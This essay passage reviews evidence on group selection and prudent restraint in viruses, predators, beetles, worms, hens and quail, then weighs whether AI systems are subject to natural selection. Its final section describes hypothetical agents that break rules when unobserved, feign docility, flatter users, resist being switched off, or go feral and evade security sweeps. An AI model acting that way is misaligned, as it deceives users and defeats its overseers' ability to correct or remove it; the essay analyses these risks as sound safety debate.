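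A virus may also lose nothing by holding back. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* describes an experiment in which viruses spent 550 generations on agar plates, spreading outwards through a layer of bacteria. One mutation made them slower to stick to bacteria. The less sticky viruses drifted further before infecting a cell and cleared larger patches, with more virus per unit of area. A virus surrounded almost entirely by its own descendants gains from sparing the nearest bacteria, much as Lack's bird gains from laying six eggs.

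One of these viruses can found a population of near-identical copies, and an experimenter can keep populations apart. Foxes, however, mate with unrelated foxes and move between valleys. So although the experiments make it much harder to say that selection can't produce costly restraint, they give little idea of how often it does so in larger animals.

### Predators that lose their best prey

Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg looked for a way that prudence could evolve without constant booms and collapses. They noticed that most predators eat several kinds of prey, but the earlier models included only one.

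A small example, using their equations, shows why this matters. Let each prey species have an abundance of 1 when nothing eats it, and measure attack rates so that a rate of 1 on a fully abundant prey is just enough for a predator to replace itself. With one predator species, the abundance of each prey settles at

1 − (attack rate on that prey × number of predators)

The number of predators settles where they eat just enough to replace themselves. At that point, the attack rate on each prey species times that species' abundance, summed over all the prey species, equals 1. The sum of the attack rates alone is the predator's basic reproduction number. Suppose an aggressive predator attacks each of three prey species 2.5 times as effectively as a cautious one.

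| | Best prey | Second prey | Third prey | Reproduction number on arrival | Reproduction number later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious predator | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Aggressive predator | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The cautious predator's abundance settles at 0.38, which leaves the best prey at 0.24 (1 − 2 × 0.38). For the aggressive predator, the same calculation gives an abundance of 0.21 for the predator and −0.05 (1 − 5 × 0.21) for the best prey. Abundance can't be negative, so that prey species dies out. If it had been the only prey, the predators would have become scarce before they could wipe it out, but here they can keep eating the other two species.

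The aggressive predator survives, but on prey that suits it poorly. If a disease or a new rival then halves every kind of prey, the cautious predator survives with a reproduction number of 1.3, while the aggressive one dies out because its number is 0.75. An observer would probably blame the disease or rival, although the predator had made itself vulnerable long before by destroying its best prey.

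In the full model, the computer builds a community by adding species to a single patch, which represents one of many. The patch starts with 20 prey species and 10 predators. Each new species is equally likely to be predator or prey. The attack strengths between it and the residents are random, and they vary so much that a predator usually depends on only a few of its possible prey. The computer simulates the populations until they settle, removes any species that has nearly vanished, and adds another. A new predator inherits its general level of aggressiveness from a predator already in the patch, with a random mutation.

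The patch came to hold an average of about 260 prey species and 147 predator species, though the individual species kept changing. Predator aggressiveness settled at the same level even when the first predators' aggressiveness differed a hundredfold between runs. Once it had settled, new predators had an average reproduction number of about 17, or about 7 in a simplified version of the model. More aggressive predators entered a community more easily, but this advantage levelled off, and they lasted for less time after entering.

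This result also depends on an assumption about mutations. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg assumed that most mutations make a predator worse at catching prey and only about 20% raise its attack rate. Without this assumption, predators would evolve to be so aggressive that they eventually all died out. Even at the level of aggression where the model settles, slightly more aggressive populations still start more new populations, but harmful mutations cancel out this advantage. The assumption is realistic, since random changes damage a working hunter more often than they improve it. But it means the model's predators are prudent partly because selection for aggression weakens, not because it reverses.

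The main model also treats all members of a population as equally aggressive, so it leaves out Wynne-Edwards's original problem of a greedy individual among prudent members of its own species. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg report a separate analysis in which such cheats did not fundamentally change the outcome, but they say simulations should still explicitly include evolution from one generation to the next, along with many patches and continuous space.

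### Fish, plankton and invaders

The theory predicts that established predators have reproduction numbers not far above 1. Fisheries scientists measure a closely related quantity called steepness. This is the number of young fish that join the adult stock each year after fishing has cut the stock to 20% of its natural size, as a fraction of the number that joined before fishing. Steepness would be 0.2 if each adult always produced the same number of surviving young. Estimates for real stocks cluster around 0.8, and nobody had satisfactorily explained why.

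Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg think evolved prudence explains the pattern. In their model, a stock with a reproduction number of R has a steepness of (1 + 4R)/25, so a steepness of 0.8 corresponds to an R of 4.75. But scientists usually estimate steepness by fitting a different curve, the Beverton–Holt, for which 0.8 corresponds to an R of 16. Both values of R are above 1 but not enormous, so the match is rather loose. The pattern was also known before the theory, and other theories might fit it equally well.

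From laboratory measurements, biologists can calculate the lowest density of food on which a planktonic animal could maintain itself. For small drifting animals in the ocean, this density is close to the actual density of food, and often above it, perhaps because food occurs in patches. It would be far below the actual density if the animals were much better at feeding than they had to be. Freshwater is usually richer in food, and water fleas there filter water about a tenth as fast for their size as marine copepods that live in a similar way.

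Prudent feeders would produce this pattern, but greedy ones might too. Animals whose numbers depend on food will multiply until they have eaten it down to roughly the level at which they can just survive, whatever their attack rate. Slow filtering could also be a cause of the richer food in freshwater rather than an adaptation to it. A better test would compare the food animals need with the food there would be without them.

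The most distinctive prediction is that when people introduce a predator that is too aggressive for its new community, it should multiply quickly, deplete its prey, and level off. Later it should decline, often for a reason that seems unrelated to its prey.

Signal crayfish from North America fit this well. Over 40 years, researchers followed populations introduced into 44 Swedish lakes. Most grew quickly and then levelled off, but 41% collapsed after an average of 10.8 years and did not recover. The researchers ruled out predatory eels and crayfish plague as causes, and suggested that the crayfish had overexploited their food. In New Zealand, Argentine ants had disappeared from 40% of 150 sites where they had been recorded, and other ants recovered afterwards.

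In the Black Sea, a comb jelly that eats plankton and fish larvae exceeded a kilogram per square metre in 1989, and anchovies declined sharply. The comb jelly's numbers fell to about a fifth over the next three years. They fell again in 1999, after the arrival of a second comb jelly that eats almost nothing but the first. Lionfish from the Indian and Pacific Oceans spread through the reefs of the Bahamas. Their numbers there grew by about 70% a year, levelled off for at least two years, and then fell in some places by up to 99%. In the northern Gulf of Mexico, lionfish declined by more than three-quarters between 2017 and 2019. Many had a skin disease, but the decline continued after the disease peaked in 2017.

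These cases support the claim that overexploiting prey can eventually ruin a predator, but they are less convincing as evidence for the whole theory. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg chose four well-studied invasions to illustrate the pattern, and they say that only a careful survey could show how common it is. Because the final decline can have almost any immediate cause, a collapse supports the theory only if someone also shows that the loss of prey had weakened the predator. And a newcomer's failure doesn't show that native predators avoid the same fate by costly restraint, because their prey may have had longer to evolve defences against them.

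Rossberg predicts that lionfish in their new range will eventually evolve restraint, because those that feed less ferociously should occupy a reef for longer and have more chances to colonise others. For a more direct test, biologists could raise young from old and new populations in identical tanks and measure how fast they catch prey. If the old populations had become slower hunters, the biologists would still need to find out whether a faster hunter among them would leave more young than its neighbours.

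## What happens when breeders select whole groups?

It is hard to tell whether a trait spread in the wild because groups without it died out. In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide which groups leave descendants and see what evolves, as the biologist Michael Wade did with red flour beetles in the 1970s.

### Wade's beetles

Wade (1976) started small populations of beetles and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment, Wade took the founders for the next round from the populations with the most adults, and in another, from those with the fewest. All the founders of each new population came from one old population, so beetles from different populations didn't mix. In the control treatment, Wade did not choose between populations, which left only selection among the beetles within each one.

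The selected populations responded within three or four generations and sometimes differed from the controls by more than 200%. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, populations selected for high numbers averaged 178 beetles and those selected for low numbers averaged 20. The controls fell from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine 37-day intervals.

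The populations selected for high numbers therefore ended up more than three times as large as the controls, but no larger than the controls had been at the start. Choosing the largest populations had mostly prevented a decline.

Wade attributed that decline to selection among individuals. Cannibalism is one way this could happen. Flinn and Campbell (2012), in *Effects of Flour Conditioning on Cannibalism of T. castaneum Eggs and Pupae*, call it a very important influence on the beetles' numbers, and found that larvae ate the most eggs, about 12 in four days. A larva that eats an egg gets a meal and removes a future competitor, but the population loses a beetle. Selection within a population can therefore favour cannibals even as the population shrinks. Inbreeding may also have contributed. Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000), in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*,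 say it generally reduced numbers in the flour beetle experiments.

Breeding for small populations seems to be easier than breeding for large ones. Baer and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Wade and David McCauley varied the number of adults that founded each population. Selection for larger populations worked with 6 or 12 founders, but not with 24 or 48. Selection for smaller populations worked even with 24 or 48.

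### Did the beetles eat their young instead of breeding less?

Yudkowsky retells Wade's experiment in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* as a warning against expecting nature to share human tastes. He describes only the groups selected for low numbers. In these, he writes, the adult beetles "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than restrain their breeding. He thinks a wish for natural harmony misled biologists such as Wynne-Edwards. Anyone who had simply asked what selection for small groups would favor, he argues, would have thought of eating other animals' young long before restraint.

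Wade's 1976 results support part of this. Some of the populations selected for low numbers had more cannibalism than the controls. In others the beetles took longer to develop, and in others they laid fewer eggs. Wade explained that "there are many ways to achieve low population size". He named fecundity, development time, body weight and cannibalism as partial causes of the differences between treatments. Slow development lowers the number of adults counted on day 37 because some beetles are still larvae.

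On average, adults from the low-number populations ate fewer eggs and young than control adults did, and about as many as adults from the high-number populations. Yudkowsky may also have been wrong to attribute the low numbers to cannibalism by adults. Baer and colleagues cite Wade's 1979 paper for the finding that population size evolved through larvae eating eggs.

The 1976 results do not support the detail about female larvae. Wade recorded the sex ratio of the surviving young. If some populations had eaten mainly females, their sex ratios should have differed from those of the other low-number populations, but they did not clearly differ.

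The beetles ate their young, but some populations also laid fewer eggs. This doesn't show that they evolved restraint, since inbred beetles may lay fewer eggs because they are unhealthy. The experiment also wasn't a direct test of Wynne-Edwards's idea, because Wade chose populations by the number of adults, not by whether their food lasted.

Yudkowsky's general warning still holds after these corrections. Someone who selects for small populations, hoping for restraint, may get animals that eat their own kind, develop slowly or lay few eggs, and the result may differ from one population to the next.

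### Worms that came out late

A later experiment with parasitic worms also lowered a count in an unexpected way. Bashey and Lively (2009), in *Group Selection on Population Size Affects Life-History Patterns in the Entomopathogenic Nematode*, used worms that infect caterpillars, kill them and breed in the carcasses. The worms in each caterpillar formed a group. The researchers infected each caterpillar with about 15 worms and counted the young that came out. They then infected new caterpillars with the worms from the carcass that had produced the most, or the fewest, young for its size.

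Selection worked in only one of three experiments, where it produced a difference of about 40% between the high-number and low-number lines. In that experiment, the count ended 28 days after infection. Worms in the low-number lines were larger and came out later, and after day 28 these lines released more than twice as many worms a day as the high-number lines. The low-number lines still produced fewer worms in total, because so few came out that late. But some of their apparent restraint was delay, which lowered the count in a way that resembles reward hacking.

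The two failed experiments used worms that had spent more generations in the laboratory and so may have had less inherited variation for selection to act on. Bashey and Lively write that evolutionary responses to this kind of selection "may be a rare finding".

### Muir's hens

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes fatally, and egg producers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried to breed hens that could live together with their beaks intact. He housed hens with the same father in a cage together, and kept or rejected the whole family based on how the family performed (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996).

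Between the second and sixth generations, yearly mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. Most of the drop came by the third generation. Unselected hens that lived alone, with no other birds to peck them, had a mortality of 9.1%.

Over the same period, eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. This average includes hens that died during the year, so it depends on both survival and laying. The average hen survived 169 days in the second generation and 348 in the sixth. The laying rate rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hens per day. Multiplying days by rate gives 88 and 237 eggs, close to the numbers Muir reported. Better survival alone would have raised the total to about 181, and faster laying alone to about 115, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

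Muir and his colleague J. V. Craig compared selecting whole groups of hens with selecting the best individual layers, starting from the same stock. When they selected individuals, egg production fell, the hens pecked out one another's feathers, and more of them died.

A made-up example shows why. Four hens share a cage, and each would lay 240 eggs a year if they all left one another alone. If one hen bullies the others and takes their food, she lays 20 more eggs, but each of the other three lays 40 fewer.

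| Bullies in the cage | Eggs from each bully | Eggs from each peaceable hen | Eggs from the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 240 | 960 |
| 1 | 260 | 200 | 860 |
| 2 | 220 | 160 | 760 |
| 3 | 180 | 120 | 660 |
| 4 | 140 | – | 560 |

In every mixed cage, a bully lays 60 more eggs than a peaceable hen. A breeder who always picks the best layer in a mixed cage will pick a bully, and the average will eventually fall from 240 eggs to 140. A breeder who instead picks the cages that lay the most eggs will pick the ones without bullies. The first breeder credits a hen with the eggs she gained at her neighbours' expense but ignores the larger number her neighbours lost.

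The same reversal has occurred in other species. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that choosing individual plants with large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves, and that choosing the beetles most inclined to leave their population produced beetles that left less often. Presumably a plant grows the largest leaves in its pot partly by shading the others, and its offspring then shade one another.

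Muir's hens became less aggressive only in some settings. In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) compared them with unselected hens from the same stock and with a commercial strain. In cages of twelve, the group-selected hens fought least and the commercial hens fought most. But in staged contests between pairs of birds, the selected hens behaved no differently from the unselected ones, and the selected males were more aggressive than unselected males. The breeding programme had measured how long hens survived in shared cages and how many eggs they laid, and a male's aggression affected neither.

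### Quail with and without their relatives

Some biologists say that Muir's result was kin selection, because the hens in each cage were related. David Sloan Wilson, writing for Prosocial World, replies that both of Muir's methods used cages of sisters, so kinship can't explain why the methods had opposite results. That is a good answer, but it doesn't show that kinship was unimportant. To find out, an experimenter has to vary how closely the hens in a cage are related and keep the selection method the same.

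Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, did this with cages of 16 quail. They bred for weight at 43 days and counted any bird that died before then, usually from pecking, fighting or cannibalism, as weighing zero. The birds in a cage all had the same father in one line, and each had a different father in the other. The researchers chose parents in both lines with the same standard statistical method, which uses the weights of a bird and its relatives.

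The experiment ran for 17 overlapping rounds of selection. Weight rose by 1.30 g per round in the family cages and by 0.13 g in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

The researchers' estimates of genetic effects on weight can explain most of the tenfold difference. A quail's genes affect its own weight and, slightly, the weight of each of its 15 cage-mates. The inherited variance is 24.60 for the effect on its own weight and 1.04 for the effect on each cage-mate. The covariance between the two effects is −1.2, so birds that inherit fast growth tend to slow their neighbours' growth a little.

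Suppose a breeder simply picks the heaviest birds. The next generation's gain depends on the covariance between a bird's own weight and the total effect of its genes on all the birds in a cage. If the birds in each cage are unrelated, this is

24.60 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6

The harm to neighbours cancels nearly three-quarters of the gain. But if the birds in each cage are half-siblings, a heavy bird has probably grown up among relatives that did it little harm, and it shares many of their genes. With a relatedness of ¼, this adds

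¼ × 15 × (15 × 1.04 − 1.2) = 54

The total is then 60.6, about nine times as much as in the mixed cages. This calculation is rougher than the researchers' method, but it shows how a bird's small effects on 15 neighbours can together matter more than its own growth.

Breeders can get most of this benefit without choosing whole families. Muir and colleagues calculated that giving the group's performance 20% of the weight in each decision would be nearly as good as the best possible rule. It would also cause less inbreeding, because more families would contribute parents.

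### Why the results may not carry over to the wild

In 1997 Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, and Lori Stevens reviewed the laboratory experiments on group selection. Every experiment had found a significant response, and the responses were larger than the classic models suggested. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight 2005) lists twelve studies in an updated review, all successful, eight of which used flour beetles. The list leaves out an experiment by Baer and colleagues, who bred small fish for high or low numbers per tank and found no response after six rounds of selection.

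The models may have underestimated the effect of group selection for two reasons. Many assumed that survivors from different groups mix before forming new groups, whereas Wade kept each population's descendants together, so differences could build up from round to round. Most also assumed that the effects of separate genes simply add up, but in the experiments, selection between groups could also act on how animals affect one another.

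Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for several traits, including the size of one species' population. The communities responded to selection. The differences between the selected lines disappeared when he separated the species, and they did not return when he paired beetles from the selected lines with unselected beetles of the other species. The change in population size depended on the particular combination of beetles, so breeders could not have produced it by selecting individuals of either species.

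Interactions can also make groups differ when they start out almost the same. Wilson and his student William Swenson mixed soil in a blender and added a little to each of many pots of sterilised soil. Every pot received millions of microbes from the same mixture, but only some grew a mat of algae. The researchers then started new pots with soil from under the largest or smallest plants. After several rounds, the two kinds of soil had different effects on plant growth. These results weaken the argument that selection between groups must have little effect whenever groups have many founders.

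These experiments show what happens when something removes most groups and lets a few chosen ones replace them, but not how often that happens in nature. In a laboratory, the experimenter creates the selection between groups, which is the between-group term of the Price equation and may be close to zero in the wild. Muir and colleagues write that group selection works best when groups are small, their members are related, there is little migration, and no survivors of a failed group breed elsewhere. They add that these conditions seem so rare that most biologists consider this kind of group selection an unlikely explanation of cooperation in nature. But they also say that conditions may often suit a mixture of individual and group selection.

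Wilson thinks critics dismiss the laboratory evidence too easily. He says that the experimental groups form much as natural groups might, and that anyone who finds the conditions artificial should run another experiment with different ones. The fish experiment did use conditions less favourable to group selection. Its populations restarted with about 44 fish, and the researchers mixed the fish from the two chosen tanks each time. Critics would expect the lack of response under these conditions, but Baer and colleagues suspect instead that the fish lacked heritable differences in behaviour like the beetles' cannibalism. This single experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because it changed the species as well as the conditions.

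Field studies have found selection between groups in nature, but in 2005 Goodnight acknowledged that nobody had yet tested experimentally whether wild populations evolve in response to it. Stevens and colleagues measured wild jewelweed plants and their neighbours within 25 centimetres, because plants further away made little difference. Larger plants produced more flowers of one kind, but plants with larger neighbours produced fewer. The two effects were about equally strong, so a plant's gain from being large was roughly cancelled if its neighbours were just as large.

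## Are AI systems themselves subject to natural selection?

Muir chose which hens would breed, and an AI company makes a similar choice when it tests several versions of a model and releases one. The claim that AI systems evolve is about such choices within a population of many systems, whereas most of the comparisons so far have been about training a single network. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a training run as the development of one organism, and looks for selection only among finished models and the models people derive from them.

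### What AI systems copy and inherit

A company that offers a popular model runs the same weights on many computers at once, which makes the model more common without changing it. A model can also have descendants that differ from it, when someone fine-tunes it (trains it a little further for a particular purpose) or its maker builds a successor. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights. A successor trained from scratch does not, but its makers usually reuse training data, software and design ideas. Hendrycks counts this as inheritance, because his argument requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones. Ideas also pass between rivals. Google's Chrome browser was so successful that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

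In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the biologist Paul Rainey describes today's large language models as systems that persist while companies retrain and update them, so improvements build up although the system has no offspring. On this view, a new version is more like an adult who has learned something than like a child. This matters because selection needs a population of variants, and there are very few if a few companies each keep improving one leading model.

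Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, form a much larger population. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used developers' records there to draw family trees. One IBM model's family contained 147 models. The IBM model had 18 direct descendants, most of them compressed versions, and only two of those had descendants of their own. Models in the same family resembled one another more than randomly paired models did.

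However, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child, a pattern that random mutation would not produce. If a model has 100 traits and two developers each change ten at random, their versions will differ from each other in nearly 20. But if both developers make the same eight changes and each adds two of their own, their versions will differ from each other in only four traits, while each differs from the parent in ten.

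So people with similar aims seem to be changing models in similar ways. Laufer and colleagues compared the text that describes each model, not its weights or behaviour, and some of the similarity may come from developers using the same templates. They also found that descriptions tended to get shorter from parent to child, and that models supporting many languages tended to have descendants supporting only English. Nobody decided these trends for the whole population, but they could have arisen without selection. If most developers write shorter descriptions than the ones they started from, short descriptions will become common even if they don't affect how often people copy a model.

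Some of the variation in AI agents now comes from other AI systems. *DarwinX* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which software varies an agent's "harness", the program that connects a language model to its tools, and keeps versions that score well on benchmarks. An agent's score varies when it repeats the same tasks, so some winners are just lucky. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, only about half of a winner's lead will reappear in a second test.

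Lewontin's three ingredients are therefore all present, at least among open-weight models and agents. But they are also present on a dog breeder's farm.

### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks expects businesses and armed forces to adopt whichever agents work best, because those that hold back will lose to their rivals. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that would help and nobody would notice. Hendrycks thinks agents with weak constraints will therefore generally do better, so companies will copy them. He expects the same of agents that only seem useful, agents that acquire money or influence, and agents that are hard to switch off because a business has come to depend on them.

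People also become less careful with systems that have worked well. If an agent has produced good advertisements for a year, its owner may stop checking them to save money and then let it plan whole campaigns. A few responsible developers could not prevent this, because others would supply systems with fewer ethical constraints, and those systems would spread.

Hendrycks sees the beginning of this trend in the history of AI. Deep Blue played chess by rules that people could inspect. Later programs taught themselves to play, and language models had abilities that their developers discovered only after release. This shows that developers will give up a safety property for better performance. It is weaker evidence that selfishness improves performance, since a program that teaches itself chess is harder to understand than Deep Blue but no more selfish.

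### Selfish effects and selfish motives

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system wants to spread. An AI system that takes over someone's job can be selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, gives the example of AI systems that help people build AI that is more intelligent but harder for humans to interpret. This reduces human control, so it counts as selfish behaviour even if everyone involved meant well.

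In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich focus more on motives. They would call an AI agent selfish if its own continued existence were one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. They point out that cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them. Describing the spaniel's genes as cleverly manipulating breeders adds nothing to this explanation, and it doesn't show that spaniels want to dominate anyone.

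A system can have either kind of selfishness without the other. A chatbot that flatters its users may spread because they enjoy the flattery, even if their decisions get worse and the chatbot has no interest in its own survival. An agent that wanted to survive and openly resisted being switched off would probably have few descendants, because its developers would withdraw it. Selection, like training, can favour a motive only through the behaviour it produces.

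Selfish effects can do a great deal of harm without a selfish motive, as they do in viruses. But a motive makes a system's behaviour harder to contain, because an agent that wants to survive may find a way around a new safeguard, whereas a chatbot that flatters its users will just go on flattering them.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models do not really deceive, because a deployed model's spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. This claim seems too strong. One conversation hardly affects a model's future, but if models that mislead users get better ratings in thousands of conversations, companies may keep those models and build on them. That would be selection for misleading behaviour, but it would not show that the models wanted to survive.

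### Can people domesticate AI?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses these broad conditions to establish that natural selection applies, then draws conclusions that hold only when humans aren't doing the selecting. In nature, aggression often helps an animal to reproduce. In many dog breeds it hinders reproduction, because people kill dangerous dogs or prevent them from breeding. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, yet it has produced obedient animals.

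They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, the AI systems they discuss are domesticated, because people decide what to build and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. People also try to remove systems that seem deceptive or power-seeking.

AI development also differs from ordinary natural selection. Engineers can make large changes at once because they have some idea of what the changes will do. Companies borrow from rivals as well as from their own earlier models, so lines of descent mix.

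Market competition does not necessarily undo this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in Pan Am's security and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

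These examples show that competition can reward safety when buyers or regulators notice danger. A plane crash is hard to miss, and it kills the airline's own customers. An agent's misconduct may be hidden, and its victims may be people who never chose to use it. Suppose that agents which secretly break rules win 5% more business each year than honest ones, and that auditors catch and withdraw a fraction p of them. The rule-breakers become more common only if

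1.05 × (1 − p) > 1

which means that p must be below about 4.8%. Much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics is about how large p will be.

Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their skill at killing. Boudry and Friederich argue only that human-directed selection does not favour selfishness by default. Their argument no longer applies if AI systems "go feral", meaning they reproduce without human supervision. This could happen by accident, or someone could deliberately set up a contest in which the surviving machines build the next generation. If the copies also varied, selection would favour whatever helped them survive and spread. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

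Boudry and Friederich are less worried that a selfish system might pretend to be docile so that people would keep it. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is true, but selection always works on existing variation, and tests may miss a competent deceptive system that training produced for some other reason. They would not call this Darwinian unless selfishness built up gradually over many generations, and they admit that the distinction would be little comfort if the result were catastrophic.

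### Breeders and ecosystems

Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, and the systems that spread are those that are good at spreading there.

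Tierra, a program that the ecologist Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago, shows how software can form an ecosystem. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Ray's small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody specified what counted as success. Parasites evolved that skipped part of the work of copying and relied on neighbouring programs for it. The hosts became resistant, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. These programs couldn't want anything, so Tierra is a clear case of selfish effects without selfish motives. Because it ran inside a closed environment, it doesn't show how likely such programs are to arise outside one.

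The two sides disagree about how close current research comes to this. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Because the agents write code, an improved agent can also become better at improving agents. By the definitions both sides use, this is breeding because, as Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, people still chose the coding tests that decide which agents have descendants.

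Müller and colleagues also think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which is what lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill alone doesn't create a wish to escape. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so the example is weak evidence about agents that write software and use computers.

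In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI will have to judge systems by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A test of 100,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a billion tasks in use would produce about a thousand disasters. Boudry points out that breeders have always worked this way, and knew nothing about genes until recently. But his paper with Friederich also mentions that breeding potatoes has often produced poisonous ones, and AI may be harder to breed safely because, unlike potatoes, it is becoming more intelligent.

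### Faster change and imperfect control

Developers can write what one AI system has learned into the weights or software of the next. This resembles Lamarckian inheritance, named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals inherit traits their parents acquired during their lives. It is one of several reasons Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve faster than living things. Developers can also combine useful parts of different models, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a language model might even work out which abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, and find the code for them instead of relying on chance mutations.

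*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a further step, in which agents themselves decide where to spend effort searching for improvements.

The process becomes less Darwinian as it speeds up, because more of the changes are planned and fewer come from selection among accidental variants. Boudry and Friederich use this to argue that even a self-improving AI would direct its own development rather than be shaped by blind selection. They may be right, but that is reassuring only if people direct the development.

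Once a population of AI systems reproduced on its own, trying to remove it could make it harder to remove. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose ten of 10,000 self-copying programs have an inherited ability to evade security software. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply until there are 10,000 again.

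| | Share of evasive programs |
|---|---|
| Before the first sweep | 0.1% |
| After one sweep | 4.8% |
| After two sweeps | 71% |
| After three sweeps | 99% |

A sweep that deleted every program would end the process, so Müller and colleagues want humans to have central and complete control over AI reproduction. They propose that agents should need human approval before deploying or hosting copies. Developers would record where a model's parts came from and review any they combined. Routine tests would penalize deception, so that deceptive systems left fewer descendants. Müller and colleagues also recommend licences, audits and staged releases.

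Applying such rules requires a way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. They suggest assessing the whole system around a model for its ability to evolve, not just how capable or deceptive the model is.

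Boudry agrees that an escaped population would probably be very hard to eliminate, but he doubts it would destroy humanity. Computer viruses and security software have been adapting to each other for decades without either winning permanently, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down feral ones. He has since criticised his opponents' appeal to the precautionary principle, because delaying a useful technology also does harm. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

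### Could people and AI evolve as a unit?

Selection might also act on people and AI systems together. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that growing dependence could turn them into "an integrated evolutionary individual subject to selection at the collective level". Something like this happened when ancient microbes that had reproduced separately merged to form the complex cells of animals and plants, which reproduce as a whole.

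For this to happen with AI, combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce as combinations and pass on how they are organised. Rainey describes two ways this might happen. AI systems could form their own reproducing lineages and enter partnerships with people, or people could pass AI systems on to their children as part of their upbringing. For example, parents might give each child a copy of the assistant that had learned from the family. If families with certain kinds of assistant then had more children, selection would favour those combinations of people and AI.

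Widely used AI could also influence human evolution without reproducing, by changing how people communicate and make decisions. Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit this description. This influence would change the conditions in which selection acts on people, but it would not by itself make people and AI into a unit that reproduces.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is setting out conditions, not making a prediction. Using the same AI system every day does not meet those conditions. A company that grows because it uses AI well doesn't meet them either, unless it produces new companies that inherit its arrangements. Pinker made much the same objection to describing the expansion of Rome as group selection. Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) adds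 that people and AI could share some properties of an evolutionary individual but would still need further organisation to count as a single mind.

### Which scenario fits today's systems?

| | Who decides what spreads | Where most variation comes from | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | The developer, influenced by customers | Planned changes by engineers | Breeder |
| Open-weight models | Many developers and users | Fine-tuning and combining models | Many independent breeders |
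| Autonomous agents | Mostly developers, through tests | Changes by engineers and by AI systems | Breeder, but with less human involvement |

Commercial models fit the breeder scenario best, since a company can change a model or stop offering it. But customers also influence which models survive, usually without meaning to shape future ones. Darwin called this unconscious selection when farmers kept the animals they liked best and gradually changed the breed without planning to. People who choose the assistant that agrees with them may be selecting for flattery in the same way. This can happen long before any system reproduces on its own.

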